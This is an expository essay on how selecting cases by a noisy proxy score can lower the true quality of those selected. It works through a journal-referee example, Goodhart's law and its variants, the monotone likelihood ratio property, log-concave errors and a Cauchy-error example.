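# How Selecting on a Proxy Can Reverse Its Relationship to the Goal

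## Proxy, goal and selection: what counts as a reversal

Selection on a proxy means choosing cases by something measurable because the property that matters can't be observed when the choice is made. Banks lend by credit rating, universities admit by test score, and developers of language models may keep whichever output a learned scorer rates highest. Higher-scoring cases are usually better, so raising the required score usually improves the selection. Under some conditions, though, raising it makes the selection worse, even when the measurement is unbiased and nobody is trying to cheat it.

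Lagziel and Lehrer (2019), in *A Bias of Screening*, imagine a journal editor who cannot see how good a submitted paper is and relies on referees. Of the papers she receives, 10% deserve a C+, 40% a B−, 40% a B+ and 10% an A−. The referees grade a paper correctly with probability 0.8, two grades too high with probability 0.1, and two grades too low with probability 0.1. These errors average zero and don't depend on the paper's quality.

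In this example, 1,000 papers arrive, and grades are numbered from 1 (C−) to 9 (A+). The papers' true average is 5.0, which is what the editor would get by publishing everything or choosing at random. If she publishes every paper graded A− or better, she takes the top 13%, and their true average is 6.69. If she publishes only those graded A or better, she takes the top 5%, and their true average drops to 6.2.

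This happens because no paper in the pile deserves an A, so every A is a mistake. A tenth of the 400 B+ papers, 40 in all, were graded two grades too high and received an A. Ten A− papers were also graded two grades too high and received an A+. The stricter rule selects only these 50 papers, four in five of which are B+ papers. It excludes the 80 papers graded A−, all of which deserved that grade.

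| Referees' grade | Papers with this grade | Their true average | Papers with this grade or better | True average of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C− (1) | 10 | 3.00 | 1,000 | 5.00 |
| C (2) | 40 | 4.00 | 990 | 5.02 |
| C+ (3) | 80 | 3.00 | 950 | 5.06 |
| B− (4) | 360 | 4.22 | 870 | 5.25 |
| B (5) | 20 | 5.00 | 510 | 5.98 |
| B+ (6) | 360 | 5.78 | 490 | 6.02 |
| A− (7) | 80 | 7.00 | 130 | 6.69 |
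| A (8) | 40 | 6.00 | 50 | 6.20 |
| A+ (9) | 10 | 7.00 | 10 | 7.00 |

More careful referees would make the editor's problem worse. Suppose they are right 99% of the time, two grades too high 0.5% of the time and two grades too low 0.5% of the time. Only two or three papers in 1,000 now get an A or A+, but the mix among those papers is the same as before, so their average is still 6.2. The average at the A− bar has risen to 6.98. The stricter rule therefore lowers the average by 0.78 of a grade, up from 0.49 with the original referees.

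The example is contrived. It has no papers that deserve a B, so a generous referee cannot move any into the A− group and lower that group's average quality. It also has no papers that deserve an A. Lagziel and Lehrer remark that the effect would survive if some correctly graded A and A+ papers were added, but on these figures that is true only if there are few of them. With 40 or more genuine A papers added to the original 1,000, the higher bar no longer lowers the average.

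### The terms

The goal, V, is the property the selector cares about but cannot observe when selecting, here the paper's true quality. The proxy or score, U, is the measured quantity, here the referees' grade. The error is X = U − V, so the score is the goal plus the error.

A threshold rule accepts every case whose score is at or above a fixed bar t. Selection pressure is how strongly a rule favours high scores, and under a threshold rule it grows as the accepted share shrinks. Manheim and Garrabrant use the same setup in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), where a regulator permits only states of a system in which a metric reaches some threshold. They note that selection pressure also takes other forms, such as evolution.

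Most of the argument uses two curves. The mean at a score, m(u) = E[V | U = u], is the expected goal of cases that score exactly u. The mean above the bar, π(t) = E[V | U ≥ t], is the expected goal of all cases that pass a bar at t. For the journal, the table lists m(u) in the third column and π(t) in the last.

A distribution is light-tailed if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, as in the normal distribution. A distribution is long-tailed if, among extreme values, a slightly larger value is almost as likely as a slightly smaller one, as in the Pareto distribution, which economists use to model wealth.

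### Four kinds of reversal

People who say that selection on a proxy "backfired" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

- The mean at a score falls: m(u) is lower at some higher score than at a lower one.
- The mean above the bar falls: a stricter threshold gives a lower π(t).
- The selected are worse than a random draw: π(t) is below E[V], the average of the whole population.
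- The correlation between score and goal, positive in the population, is negative among the selected.

In the journal example, the mean at a score falls from 7.00 for papers graded A− to 6.00 for papers graded A. The mean above the bar also falls, from 6.69 to 6.20, as the bar rises. The correlation changes sign, from 0.82 among all papers to about −0.57 among the 130 graded A− or better. But selection is never worse than a random draw, because every bar the editor could choose gives her a mean of at least 5.0. The referees are therefore always worth having, and her only mistake is to set the bar too high.

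Some of the formal literature uses the correlation as its test. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) keep the top share α of cases by score, compute the correlation between score and goal within that share, and ask what happens as α shrinks towards zero. They call the result a weak Goodhart's law if the correlation goes to about zero and a strong one if it turns negative. In their simplest weak case, the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed. Once the selection threshold is above the highest possible goal value, a higher score gives no further information about the goal, so the correlation is exactly zero and π(t) is flat. Stricter selection then discards more cases without helping or harming the goal.

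The correlation between proxy and goal can weaken even as the expected goal steadily improves. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) analyse the case where goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. As the selection threshold rises, the correlation among the selected cases falls towards zero, while their expected goal grows without limit. They call this benign, and under the definitions used here it is not a reversal of any kind. The correlation weakens because the selected cases have nearly the same score, so there is little variation in U to correlate with V, which still varies considerably. A developer or an admissions office that finds a correlation near zero among the cases it selected therefore learns very little about whether its threshold was too high.

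The two works also use their labels differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" to mean a negative correlation among the top cases, while Majka and El-Mhamdi use it for a far more drastic outcome, in which the expected goal goes to its lowest possible value. The journal has the negative correlation at the A− bar, but its expected goal stays far above the lowest possible value.

### When a higher bar lowers the average

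Whether a stricter threshold helps depends on a single comparison, and the comparison comes out of a short calculation. Let f be the density of the score, so that f(u)du is the share of cases scoring between u and u + du. The share accepted at bar t is S(t) = P(U ≥ t). The goal that the accepted cases carry between them, per case in the population, is

N(t) = ∫ m(u) f(u) du, taken from t upwards,

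and the mean above the bar is π(t) = N(t)/S(t). Raising the bar slightly removes the cases just at t. The accepted share then changes at the rate S′(t) = −f(t), and the goal carried at the rate N′(t) = −m(t)f(t). The quotient rule gives

π′(t) = [N(t)f(t) − m(t)f(t)S(t)] / S(t)²,

and, after dividing through by S(t),

**π′(t) = [f(t)/P(U ≥ t)] · (π(t) − m(t)).**

The factor in square brackets is never negative. It measures how densely the accepted cases cluster at the bar, and so how fast π(t) moves. The sign of π(t) − m(t) determines the direction. Raising the bar lowers π(t) exactly when the cases just at the bar are better than the average of those above it, in the same way that the average height of a class falls when a tall pupil leaves.

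Because grades come in steps, the version for two separate bars applies to the journal. Lagziel and Lehrer use this version in one of their proofs. Raising the bar reduces the average if and only if the cases between the two bars have a higher mean than the cases at or above the higher bar. Here, the cases between the bars are the 80 papers graded A−, which have a mean of 7.00, while the 50 papers graded higher have a mean of 6.20. The average at the lower bar is the weighted mean of the two groups, (80 × 7.00 + 50 × 6.20)/130 = 6.69.

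The formula also gives an order to the kinds of reversal, because some can occur only if others do. If m(u) rises throughout the range above t, cases above the threshold are better on average than cases at it, so π(t) exceeds m(t) and a stricter rule helps. The mean above the threshold can therefore fall only if the mean at a score falls somewhere higher up. Selection can be worse than a random draw only if π has fallen at some lower threshold, because π equals E[V] when the threshold admits everyone. A negative correlation among the cases above a threshold likewise requires some higher threshold with a lower average.

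A fall in m(u) does not always lower the mean above the bar as the bar rises. At the bottom of the editor's scale, papers graded C average 4.00 and papers graded C+ average only 3.00, so m(u) falls. But the mean above the bar rises from 5.02 to 5.06 when the editor drops the C papers, and to 5.25 when the C+ papers go too, because both groups are far worse than the papers above them. A dip in m(u) is therefore a reason to check the comparison in the formula, but not enough reason on its own to lower the bar.

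Heinsalu (2019), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening*, links the two curves by taking a score whose m(u) falls and building from it a second score whose π(t) falls. For a case of given quality, he sets the probability that the second score is at least z equal to the density of the first score at z, which works when that density declines from a maximum of 1. Learning that the second score is at least z then has the same effect on beliefs as learning that the first score is exactly z. With a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors from his proof, the expected goal is 0.58 when the first score is 1 and 0.50 when it is 2. On the second score, a bar at 1 accepts two thirds of the cases, with a mean goal of 0.58, and a bar at 2 accepts one third, with a mean of 0.50, which is no better than choosing at random. Theorists can use this construction to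 carry results about beliefs at an exact score over to thresholds. Lagziel and Lehrer worked with thresholds directly and proved that, for any bounded goal that varies, some unbiased error makes π(t) fall.

### What selection leaves alone

Selecting on U never changes m(u). The editor's rule uses only a paper's grade, so papers graded A have a true average of 6.00 whether she publishes or rejects them. Moving the cutoff only changes which grades she averages m(u) over.

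In the journal example, the dip at A was already present in the full pile of 1,000 papers, so selection exposed the dip rather than changing the relationship. The overall correlation of 0.82 didn't reveal it because 740 of the papers have grades between B− and B+, and the 50 at the top have little effect on the correlation. An editor who knew the later fate of enough earlier papers could have plotted m(u) and seen the dip before she set any bar.

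All this assumes that the cases don't change during selection. If authors learn what pleases referees, or a developer trains a model to raise its score, the population changes and m(u) may change too. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same distinction, between a regulator who selects among existing states and one who changes the system by intervening in it.

### Regression to the mean

A selected case usually turns out worse than its score. Cases get high scores partly by being good and partly by being lucky, so among high scorers the expected error is positive and the goal falls short of the score on average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the goal V and the error X are independent, both normal with mean 0 and variance 1, then the expected goal at score u is m(u) = u/2. A candidate who scores 3 has an expected goal of 1.5, and the runner-up, who scores 2, has an expected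 goal of 1.0, so the top scorer is still the best choice despite falling short of the score.

Regression to the mean differs from a reversal in how fast the expected error rises with the score. Since V = U − X, the mean of V at score u is m(u) = u − E[X | U = u]. If a one-point increase in the score comes with an increase of r in the expected error, the expected goal changes by 1 − r. When r is between 0 and 1, there is regression to the mean, and the expected goal still rises, but by less than the score. When r is above 1, the expected goal falls. In the normal example, r is one half everywhere. In the journal example, moving from A− to A raises the score by one grade and the expected error from zero to two, so r is 2.

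A selector who sees only the accepted cases has trouble telling a reversal from ordinary regression. An editor who publishes nothing below an A will find that her A papers are B+ papers on average, but she would see much the same disappointment under ordinary regression. To learn whether her bar is too high, she needs to know how the A− papers she rejected turned out.

If the relation between score and goal is known, regression to the mean is also easy to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the remedy as "just use Bayes", which means replacing each score with m(u), the expected value of the goal given that score. If m(u) rises throughout, the correction lowers the forecasts but leaves the ranking unchanged. Where m(u) dips, it changes the ranking, so the editor would put A− papers ahead of A papers.

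### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The usual name for trouble with proxies is Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Around 1970, at the Bank of England, he estimated how much money the public wants to hold at given incomes and interest rates, and found a relation that looked quite stable. The Bank used his result as one argument for ending direct controls on bank lending, since it implied that interest rates alone could manage the money supply. According to Goodhart (1997), *Whither Now?*, once the controls were gone, banks competed for deposits by offering ever better rates, the broad money supply grew much faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the relation broke down within a couple of years of his estimating it. He also noticed that in most developed countries the relation failed worst for whichever measure of money the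 central bank had chosen as its indicator.

For a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, Goodhart turned this into what he later called a jocular footnote. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that a measure stops being a good one as soon as people make it their target.

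The editor's m(u) stayed the same, but the Bank of England's changed because the banks reacted to the new regime, which altered the relation between the proxy and everything else. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that the law is about regularities that are genuine but depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected.

Later writers have stretched the law to cover both situations. The most widely used classification is by Scott Garrabrant, who distinguished four mechanisms, and he and David Manheim then gave them a more formal treatment:

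- *Regressional:* choosing by an imperfect proxy also chooses for error. Their model is a goal plus normally distributed noise.
- *Extremal:* selection pushes into a region where the usual relation no longer holds. The proxy may have been a simplification that was accurate only in the ordinary range, or the process may really be different at the extreme, as wind speed follows height by one rule near the ground and by another above the atmospheric boundary layer.
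- *Causal:* the selector acts on the system, and the action alters the relation. Someone who builds many windmills where the wind was strong slows the wind.
- *Adversarial:* other agents with aims of their own exploit the proxy. The stock example, which may be legend, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

The regressional variant, with its normal noise, produces no reversal. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the goal can be expected to be higher above a high threshold than otherwise. When only selection is at work, a fall in m(u) belongs under the extremal variant, as do the three other reversals that require such a fall: a lower mean above a stricter bar, a selection worse than a random draw, and a change of sign among the cases above the bar. The causal and adversarial variants can also produce any of the four, but by replacing m(u) with a new one.

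The journal example does not fit neatly into this scheme, because it combines the ingredients of the regressional variant, an unbiased error that is independent of the goal, with the outcome of the extremal one. The reassuring half of the regressional model depends on the shape of the noise, but the definition covers every imperfect proxy and does not mention shape. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, where the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range. That comparison fits the wind above the boundary layer better than it fits the editor, because her A-graded papers are part of the ordinary pile and a long enough record would show how good they are.

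A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, criticises the scheme from the opposite direction. It objects that the regressional variant does not seem to be something the original law was about, and that a definition of "Goodhart" wide enough to include it becomes very broad. Goodhart's own account supports the objection, since his money-demand relation failed when banks changed their behaviour, not because of an unlucky draw of errors. For working out when harder selection lowers the goal, the variant's name is less useful than two facts about the case: whether m(u) stays fixed during selection and, if so, whether it ever falls as u increases.

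## When a higher score is always better news

An editor can check whether m(u) ever falls only if she learns how good past papers really were, and most selectors never learn the true quality of past candidates. But they may know something about the errors in their measurements. For a large class of errors, this is enough for them to be sure that m(u) never falls, whatever the population looks like.

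### The monotone likelihood ratio property

Economists had long wanted to prove statements such as "good news about a firm raises its share price", but they had no workable definition of good news until Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Milgrom calls one signal more favourable than another if the first leaves every observer more optimistic than the second would, whatever she believed beforehand. She is more optimistic if she thinks the unknown quantity is at least as likely to exceed every given level, and more likely to exceed some. Here the signal is the score and the unknown quantity is the goal.

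Write f(u | v) for the density of score u among cases whose goal is v, and take two possible goal values, v₂ greater than v₁. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them after seeing the score are

P(v₂ | u) / P(v₁ | u) = [P(v₂) / P(v₁)] · [f(u | v₂) / f(u | v₁)].

The first bracket describes the population and doesn't depend on the score. The second is the likelihood ratio, and the score changes the odds only through it. The monotone likelihood ratio property holds if this ratio never falls as u rises, for every pair of goal values. A higher score then never lowers the odds, so the chance that V exceeds any given level cannot fall, and neither can the mean m(u). If the ratio always rises, so does m(u).

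If m(u) rises with u, then π(t) rises with t. Milgrom proves this directly for ranges of scores. Learning that a score lies in a range is better news when either end of the range is higher, and raising a bar raises the lower end.

The property is also necessary if the guarantee has to cover every population. Suppose that for some pair v₁ and v₂, the ratio falls between one score and a higher one. Then in a population split evenly between v₁ and v₂ cases, the higher score has the lower expected goal. The journal's referees violate the property. An A− paper gets an A− with probability 0.8 and never gets an A, while a B+ paper never gets an A− and gets an A with probability 0.1. The odds of A− quality over B+ quality therefore fall to zero as the grade rises from A− to A. A particular population may still avoid a drop in the expected goal, but only because of its composition.

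Milgrom lists the normal, the exponential and the Poisson among the distributions with the property, each with the goal as its mean. The Poisson is the usual model for the number of independent events in a fixed period. Each extra event multiplies the odds that the goal is v₂ rather than v₁ by v₂/v₁.

### Which errors have the property

If the score is the goal plus an independent error with density g, then f(u | v) = g(u − v), and the property holds exactly when g is log-concave, meaning that the slope of log g never increases. All log-concave distributions are light-tailed. *Log-Concavity and Strong Log-Concavity* (Saumard and Wellner, 2014) reviews the theory and gives many examples, including the normal, the logistic, the uniform on an interval, and the Laplace, which is two exponential distributions placed back to back.

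With normal error of variance 1, the likelihood ratio between a goal of 2 and a goal of 1 is e^(u − 1.5) at a score of u. It is 1.6 at a score of 2, 4.5 at 3 and 12.2 at 4, so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. With Laplace error of density ½e^(−|x|), the ratio rises to 2.7 at a score of 2 and stays there. The Laplace is a borderline case, in which raising an already high score may add no evidence for the higher goal but is never evidence against it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a flat π(t) with exponential error for the same reason.

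None of this restricts the goal's distribution, which can be lumpy, skewed or long-tailed. The distribution for the journal's papers is lumpy, with a gap where the B papers should be, but the gap causes no reversal if the errors are well shaped. Suppose the referees give continuous scores, with normal errors that have the same variance as before, 0.8.

| Score | True average, original errors | True average, normal errors |
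|---|---|---|
| 1 (C−) | 3.00 | 3.15 |
| 2 (C) | 4.00 | 3.38 |
| 3 (C+) | 3.00 | 3.69 |
| 4 (B−) | 4.22 | 4.03 |
| 5 (B) | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 6 (B+) | 5.78 | 5.97 |
| 7 (A−) | 7.00 | 6.31 |
| 8 (A) | 6.00 | 6.62 |
| 9 (A+) | 7.00 | 6.85 |

Both dips are gone. Raising the bar from 7 to 8 now raises the average quality of accepted papers from 6.48 to 6.72. With the original errors, the same change lowered it from 6.69 to 6.20. The papers and the typical size of the errors are the same in both columns, so the difference is entirely due to the shape of the errors.

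A short calculation shows why log-concavity works. Let ℓ be the logarithm of g. Differentiating m(u) gives

m′(u) = Cov(V, ℓ′(u − V) | U = u).

If g is log-concave, ℓ′ never increases, so ℓ′(u − v) never decreases as v increases. The covariance is then between two quantities that never decrease as V increases, so it cannot be negative. To see this, take two independent draws of V. The larger draw has at least as large a value of both quantities, so the product of the two differences is never negative, and the average of that product is twice the covariance. For normal error of variance b, the formula reduces to m′(u) = Var(V | U = u)/b, which cannot be negative, so m(u) cannot fall as u rises.

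Bradley Efron proved a stronger result in 1965 for the case where goal and error are independent and both log-concave. He showed that the expected value of any quantity that never decreases in either variable also never decreases as their sum rises (Saumard and Wellner, 2017, *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on $\mathbb{R}^2$*). Neither m(u) nor the expected error can therefore fall as the score rises. The two add up to u, so r, the rise in expected error per point of score, is always between 0 and 1, as in ordinary regression to the mean.

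The goal may differ from what the score measures. An employer may want good job performance but use a test that measures ability with some error. Saumard and Wellner describe a result of Hwang and Stefanski that covers this situation. If expected performance rises with ability, and ability and the independent test error both have log-concave distributions, then expected performance also rises with the test score. The employer still has to establish that expected performance rises with ability even at the highest levels, since a good test cannot guarantee that.

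### Updating toward the signal

Log-concavity is a stronger condition than most people would require of a well-behaved error. They would probably accept errors that are as likely to be positive as negative, with small ones more common than large ones. *Updating Toward the Signal* (Chambers and Healy, 2012) shows what such conditions do guarantee: if goal and error are independent, and each has a symmetric density with a single peak, then m(u) always lies between the population mean and the score. Chambers and Healy call this updating toward the signal.

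Whether m(u) lies between the mean and the score is a separate question from whether it rises with the score, and neither property implies the other. In the journal with normal errors, m(u) rises everywhere, but a paper with a score of 5.5 has an expected quality of 5.62, which is further from the average of 5.0 than the score itself. This is because hardly any paper in the pile has a quality of 5.5, and a paper with that score is most likely a B+. Conversely, m(u) can stay between the mean and the score while falling back towards the mean at extreme scores, as happens with some long-tailed errors. Chambers and Healy also cite their own result that, for any goal with a bounded range, some symmetric, single-peaked error makes a lower score better news than a higher one. The guarantee that a higher score is better news therefore depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger,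 not just on large errors being rarer than small ones.

Log-concavity also affects whether better measurement helps. Vaeth (2025) proves in *Imprecision Attenuates Updating* that if goal and error are both symmetric and log-concave, scaling the error up moves m(u) towards the population mean at every score. Scaling it down therefore raises the expected goal at every above-average score or leaves it unchanged. In the original journal, by contrast, more careful referees left the A papers at 6.00 and made the stricter bar more harmful.

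### Normal goal and normal error

The guarantees so far assume an error that is independent of the goal. The normal case shows what happens without independence, because it allows any covariance between the two and still has an exact solution. Let V and X be jointly normal with means of zero, Var(V) = a, Var(X) = b and Cov(V, X) = c. The score then has variance a + b + 2c, and its covariance with the goal is a + c. Define

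β = (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The remainder V − βU has zero covariance with U, and for jointly normal variables zero covariance implies independence. The remainder therefore averages zero at every score, so m(u) = βu.

The slope is the same at every score, so selection cannot change its sign. If a + c is positive, m(u) and π(t) rise without limit and neither reverses. If a + c is negative, a higher score is always worse news; for example, the slope is −0.25 when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. But the correlation is then already negative in the whole population, so an ordinary pilot sample would reveal it.

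Majka and El-Mhamdi obtain the same slope under the assumption that the goal varies more than the error. This assumption guarantees a positive slope, because the covariance c can't be as low as −a when a exceeds b, but the slope can be positive without it. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = 0, the error has four times the variance of the goal and the slope is still 0.2. Saumard and Wellner's 2017 paper gives a general condition for dependent variables, which compares second derivatives of the logarithm of their joint density. In the normal case, this condition also requires only that a + c is not negative.

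Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that a positive covariance lowers the expected goal above a given bar. With a = 4 and b = 1, the slope is 0.80 when c = 0 and 0.71 when c = 1. The decrease depends on holding the bar fixed, because a positive covariance spreads the scores out and more cases clear the same bar. If a selector instead accepts a fixed share of cases, the expected goal is proportional to (a + c)/√(a + b + 2c), which rises from 1.79 to 1.89 in the same example.

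Their other formula gives the correlation among the selected cases. As the bar t becomes very high,

Corr(V, U | U > t) ≈ (a + c)√(a + b + 2c) / (t√(ab − c²)).

The bar appears in the denominator, so the correlation shrinks towards zero as the bar rises. The table shows exact values for a = b = 1 and c = 0.

| Share accepted | Correlation among the accepted | Their expected goal |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.71 | 0.00 |
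| Top 50% | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Top 10% | 0.38 | 1.24 |
| Top 1% | 0.30 | 1.88 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.25 | 2.38 |

The correlation falls by almost two thirds while the expected goal keeps rising. In all five rows, a one-point difference in score still corresponds to a half-point difference in expected goal. The correlation weakens because the accepted scores are closer together, an effect statisticians call range restriction. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* mentions range restriction but sets it aside, since the regularity between score and goal still holds among the selected.

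### Why selection does no worse than a random draw

When the error is independent of the goal, log-concavity rules out every kind of reversal. Independence alone still rules out one kind, in which the selected cases are worse on average than a random draw, provided that the selection rule never favours a lower score over a higher one.

Let w(u) be the chance that the rule accepts a case with score u, and suppose that w never falls as u rises. A threshold rule fits, with w equal to 0 below the bar and 1 from the bar upwards. A rule that keeps the highest scorer out of n fits as well, because a higher score is more likely to beat the other n − 1. A case with goal v has the score v + X, so its overall chance of acceptance is

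p(v) = E[w(v + X)].

Raising v raises the score by the same amount whatever the error turns out to be. Because the error is independent of the goal, a higher v doesn't bring a different distribution of errors with it. So p(v) never falls as v rises. A better case is at least as likely to get through as a worse one, and the average of the accepted cases is

**E[V | accepted] = E[V] + Cov(V, p(V)) / E[p(V)].**

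The probability of acceptance, p(V), never falls as V rises, so the covariance of V and p(V) cannot be negative, for the reason given earlier. The average V among accepted cases is therefore at least E[V]. This holds if E[V] is finite and the rule accepts some cases. The error may be biased, skewed or long-tailed, but it must be independent of V, because p(v) can fall as v rises if better cases tend to have worse errors.

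An example from Milgrom shows that the average among those selected can fall all the way to this floor. A worker's effort is between 0 and 0.9, and luck adds either 0 or 1 to the profit, with equal probability. A profit of 0.1 therefore means that effort was 0.1, while a profit of 1.0 means that effort was 0. Milgrom uses the example to explain why an optimal contract may pay less for a higher profit. Suppose that effort is uniformly distributed, with an average of 0.45, and that an owner keeps the workers whose profit reaches a minimum. A minimum of 0.45 keeps three quarters of them, with an average effort of 0.525. A minimum of 1.0 keeps only the lucky half, whose average effort is 0.45, the same as for all workers. Keeping only workers with profits between 1.0 and 1.1 would give an average effort of 0.05, but that rule rejects workers with higher profits, so the floor doesn't apply.

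### The case for taking the highest score

When the proxy is the goal plus noise, Garrabrant advises choosing the option with the highest score. The score will overstate what the option is worth, but the option will still be better in expectation than those that scored lower. This is correct if m(u) keeps rising up to the best score available. Log-concave error guarantees that m(u) never falls, but error that is only independent and unbiased does not guarantee this, as the journal shows. The advice also assumes that all the options have errors from the same distribution, since a score of 3 on a very noisy test can be worth less than a score of 2 on a precise one.

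*Constructing Goodhart*, a forum essay by John Wentworth, quotes an argument by John Maxwell for the same advice. Maxwell says that if the noise is unrelated to the goal and roughly constant in size, the highest score will tend to occur where noise and goal are both high. That is true of the journal, where only A− papers can receive an A+, but the argument doesn't cover scores just below the top. A small pile of papers will usually contain no A+, so its highest grade may well be an A, which is worse news than an A−.

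Wentworth's own claim is about a more drastic failure, in which optimising an almost-correct proxy is worse than not optimising at all. He calls finding a simple model of this "surprisingly non-trivial". If not optimising means drawing at random, the floor explains the difficulty, because no such model exists when the error is independent of the goal. His claim therefore rests on weaker assumptions than Garrabrant's advice, requiring only independence and a rule that favours higher scores.

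Wentworth's example of a harmful proxy is the old story of a Soviet nail factory that managers judged by the number of nails it made, so it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. From a random starting point, he argues, pushing for more nails probably does no harm. If a mould makes giant useless nails, for example, shrinking it improves both size and number. But working factories have already made the improvements that involve no trade-off, so more of one quality now means less of another. Pushing for number may still help at first if the factory makes too few nails, but it does harm once the factory passes the best compromise.

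A reader named Miguel reduced this to two variables. The goal is x + y, the proxy is x, and the options satisfy x² + y² = 2. The best option is x = y = 1, which totals 2, while maximising x gives x = √2 and a total of 1.41. Whether selecting on x does harm depends on which options are in the pool. If they fill the whole disc evenly, y averages zero at every x, so the expected total equals x and rises to 1.41, while a random draw averages zero. If they are spread evenly along the arc where x and y are both positive, y falls as x rises. The expected total then rises to 2 at x = 1 and falls to 1.41 at the end, below the average of 1.80 for a random draw from the arc. The floor fails on the arc because the error, −y, is not independent of the goal.

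## Errors with long tails

When the error is log-concave, a higher score never lowers the estimate of the goal. A higher score can lower that estimate when the error has long tails, even if the score is just the goal plus independent noise that is symmetric around zero. Better cases still tend to score higher, but a very high score gives almost no information about the goal.

### Why a very high score stops being informative

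Let p be the density of the goal in the population and g the density of the error. By Bayes' rule, the density of the goal among cases that score exactly u is

p(v | u) = p(v) g(u − v) / ∫ p(w) g(u − w) dw.

If we divide the top and bottom of the fraction by g(u), the score enters only through ratios of the form g(u − v)/g(u). Each ratio compares the density of the error that lifts a case with goal v to the score u with the density of the error that lifts a case with goal 0 to the same score. Suppose that goals lie between 0 and 1 and that a case scores 100, so its error is between 99 and 100. A long-tailed density is almost the same at 99 as at 100, so the ratio is close to 1 for every possible goal. The fraction is therefore close to p(v), which is what the selector believed before she saw the score.

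If the error were normal with variance 1, its density at 99 would be e^99.5 times its density at 100, so the same score of 100 would be overwhelming evidence for a goal of 1 over a goal of 0.

The argument holds only if goal values near u are rare. A case with a goal value of 100 can score 100 without any error, and if there are enough such cases, a high score is still evidence of a high goal value.

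### An exact example

Suppose that skill is 0 or 1 with equal odds, and that the error has a Cauchy distribution, with density g(x) = 1/[π(1 + x²)]. The Cauchy is bell-shaped like the normal, but its tails are so long that it has no mean or variance. Bayes' rule gives

P(skill = 1 | U = u) = (1 + u²) / (2u² − 2u + 3).

The derivative of this expression is zero where u² − u − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is the golden ratio, 1.62. The probability of skill peaks at 0.72 at that score and falls at higher scores. For large u, it exceeds one half by only about 1/(2u).

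Let G(x) = ½ − arctan(x)/π be the chance that the error exceeds x. A skilled case passes a threshold t with probability G(t − 1) and an unskilled one with probability G(t), so the skilled share of the cases that pass is π(t) = G(t − 1)/[G(t − 1) + G(t)].

| Score or bar | Chance of skill at exactly this score | The same with normal error | Share scoring at least this (Cauchy) | Skilled share of those (Cauchy) |
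|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.378 | 62.5% | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.622 | 37.5% | 0.667 |
| 1.62 | 0.724 | 0.754 | 25.0% | 0.648 |
| 2 | 0.714 | 0.818 | 19.9% | 0.629 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.924 | 12.5% | 0.590 |
| 5 | 0.605 | 0.989 | 7.0% | 0.554 |
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.9999 | 3.3% | 0.526 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 1.000 | 0.3% | 0.503 |

A score of 3 is exactly as good as a score of 1, and a score of 10 is worse than either. The mean above the bar peaks at t = 1, where m(t) and π(t) are both 2/3. Beyond that point m(t) is larger than π(t), so a stricter bar lowers the average. If an employer hires the top 37.5%, two in three hires are skilled, but hiring only the top 3% yields barely more skill than hiring at random.

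A more precise test raises the peak probability of skill but doesn't make extreme scores better evidence of it. If the errors are a tenth of the size, skill is 99% likely at a score of 1.01 but still only 55% likely at a score of 10. Scores as extreme as 10 are just about ten times rarer than before. Similarly, the editor's more careful referees gave few A grades, and those grades were no more informative than before.

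### Outliers and conflicting information

Statisticians reached this result while looking for a sensible way to treat an observation that conflicts with everything else they know. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) traces the use of heavy-tailed distributions for this purpose to Bruno de Finetti in 1961. Dennis Lindley gave a first analysis in 1968, and Philip Dawid (1973), Bruce Hill (1974) and Anthony O'Hagan (1979) developed a formal theory. In *Posterior Expectations for Large Observations*, Dawid studied how the expected value of an unknown quantity changes as a single measurement of it grows without limit, which corresponds to the behavior of m(u) at very large u. He and O'Hagan gave conditions under which the measurement eventually loses its influence.

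O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) review fifty years of this work in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*. They explain that normal models usually produce a compromise between two conflicting sources of information, which is unrealistic when the compromise agrees with neither. If goal and error are both normal with variance 1, a score of 100 gives an expected goal of 50, even though a goal of 50 is fifty standard deviations from the population mean and an error of 50 is just as unlikely. In heavy-tailed models, one source typically dominates and the other is wholly or partly rejected as the conflict grows. When the error is long-tailed and the goal is well-behaved, the score is the source rejected.

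A statistician wants this behaviour. If a thermometer in a living room reads 400 degrees, the best estimate of the temperature is the one you had before the reading. A threshold rule accepts any score above the bar, so when the bar is high it accepts the cases whose scores a statistician would disregard as outliers.

Andrade and Omey (2012), in *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, give fairly easy-to-check conditions under which belief about the goal returns to the population distribution as a single score grows. The main ones are that the error has a bounded, long-tailed density and that the chance of a goal above u becomes negligible compared with the error's density at u as u grows. Their results also cover several measurements that are all extreme. Under a stricter version of the tail condition, the whole group stops affecting belief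 about the goal. These results are for simple models, and O'Hagan and Pericchi warn that the theory does not begin to cover models as complex as those statisticians routinely use.

### Fifty firms and lasting luck

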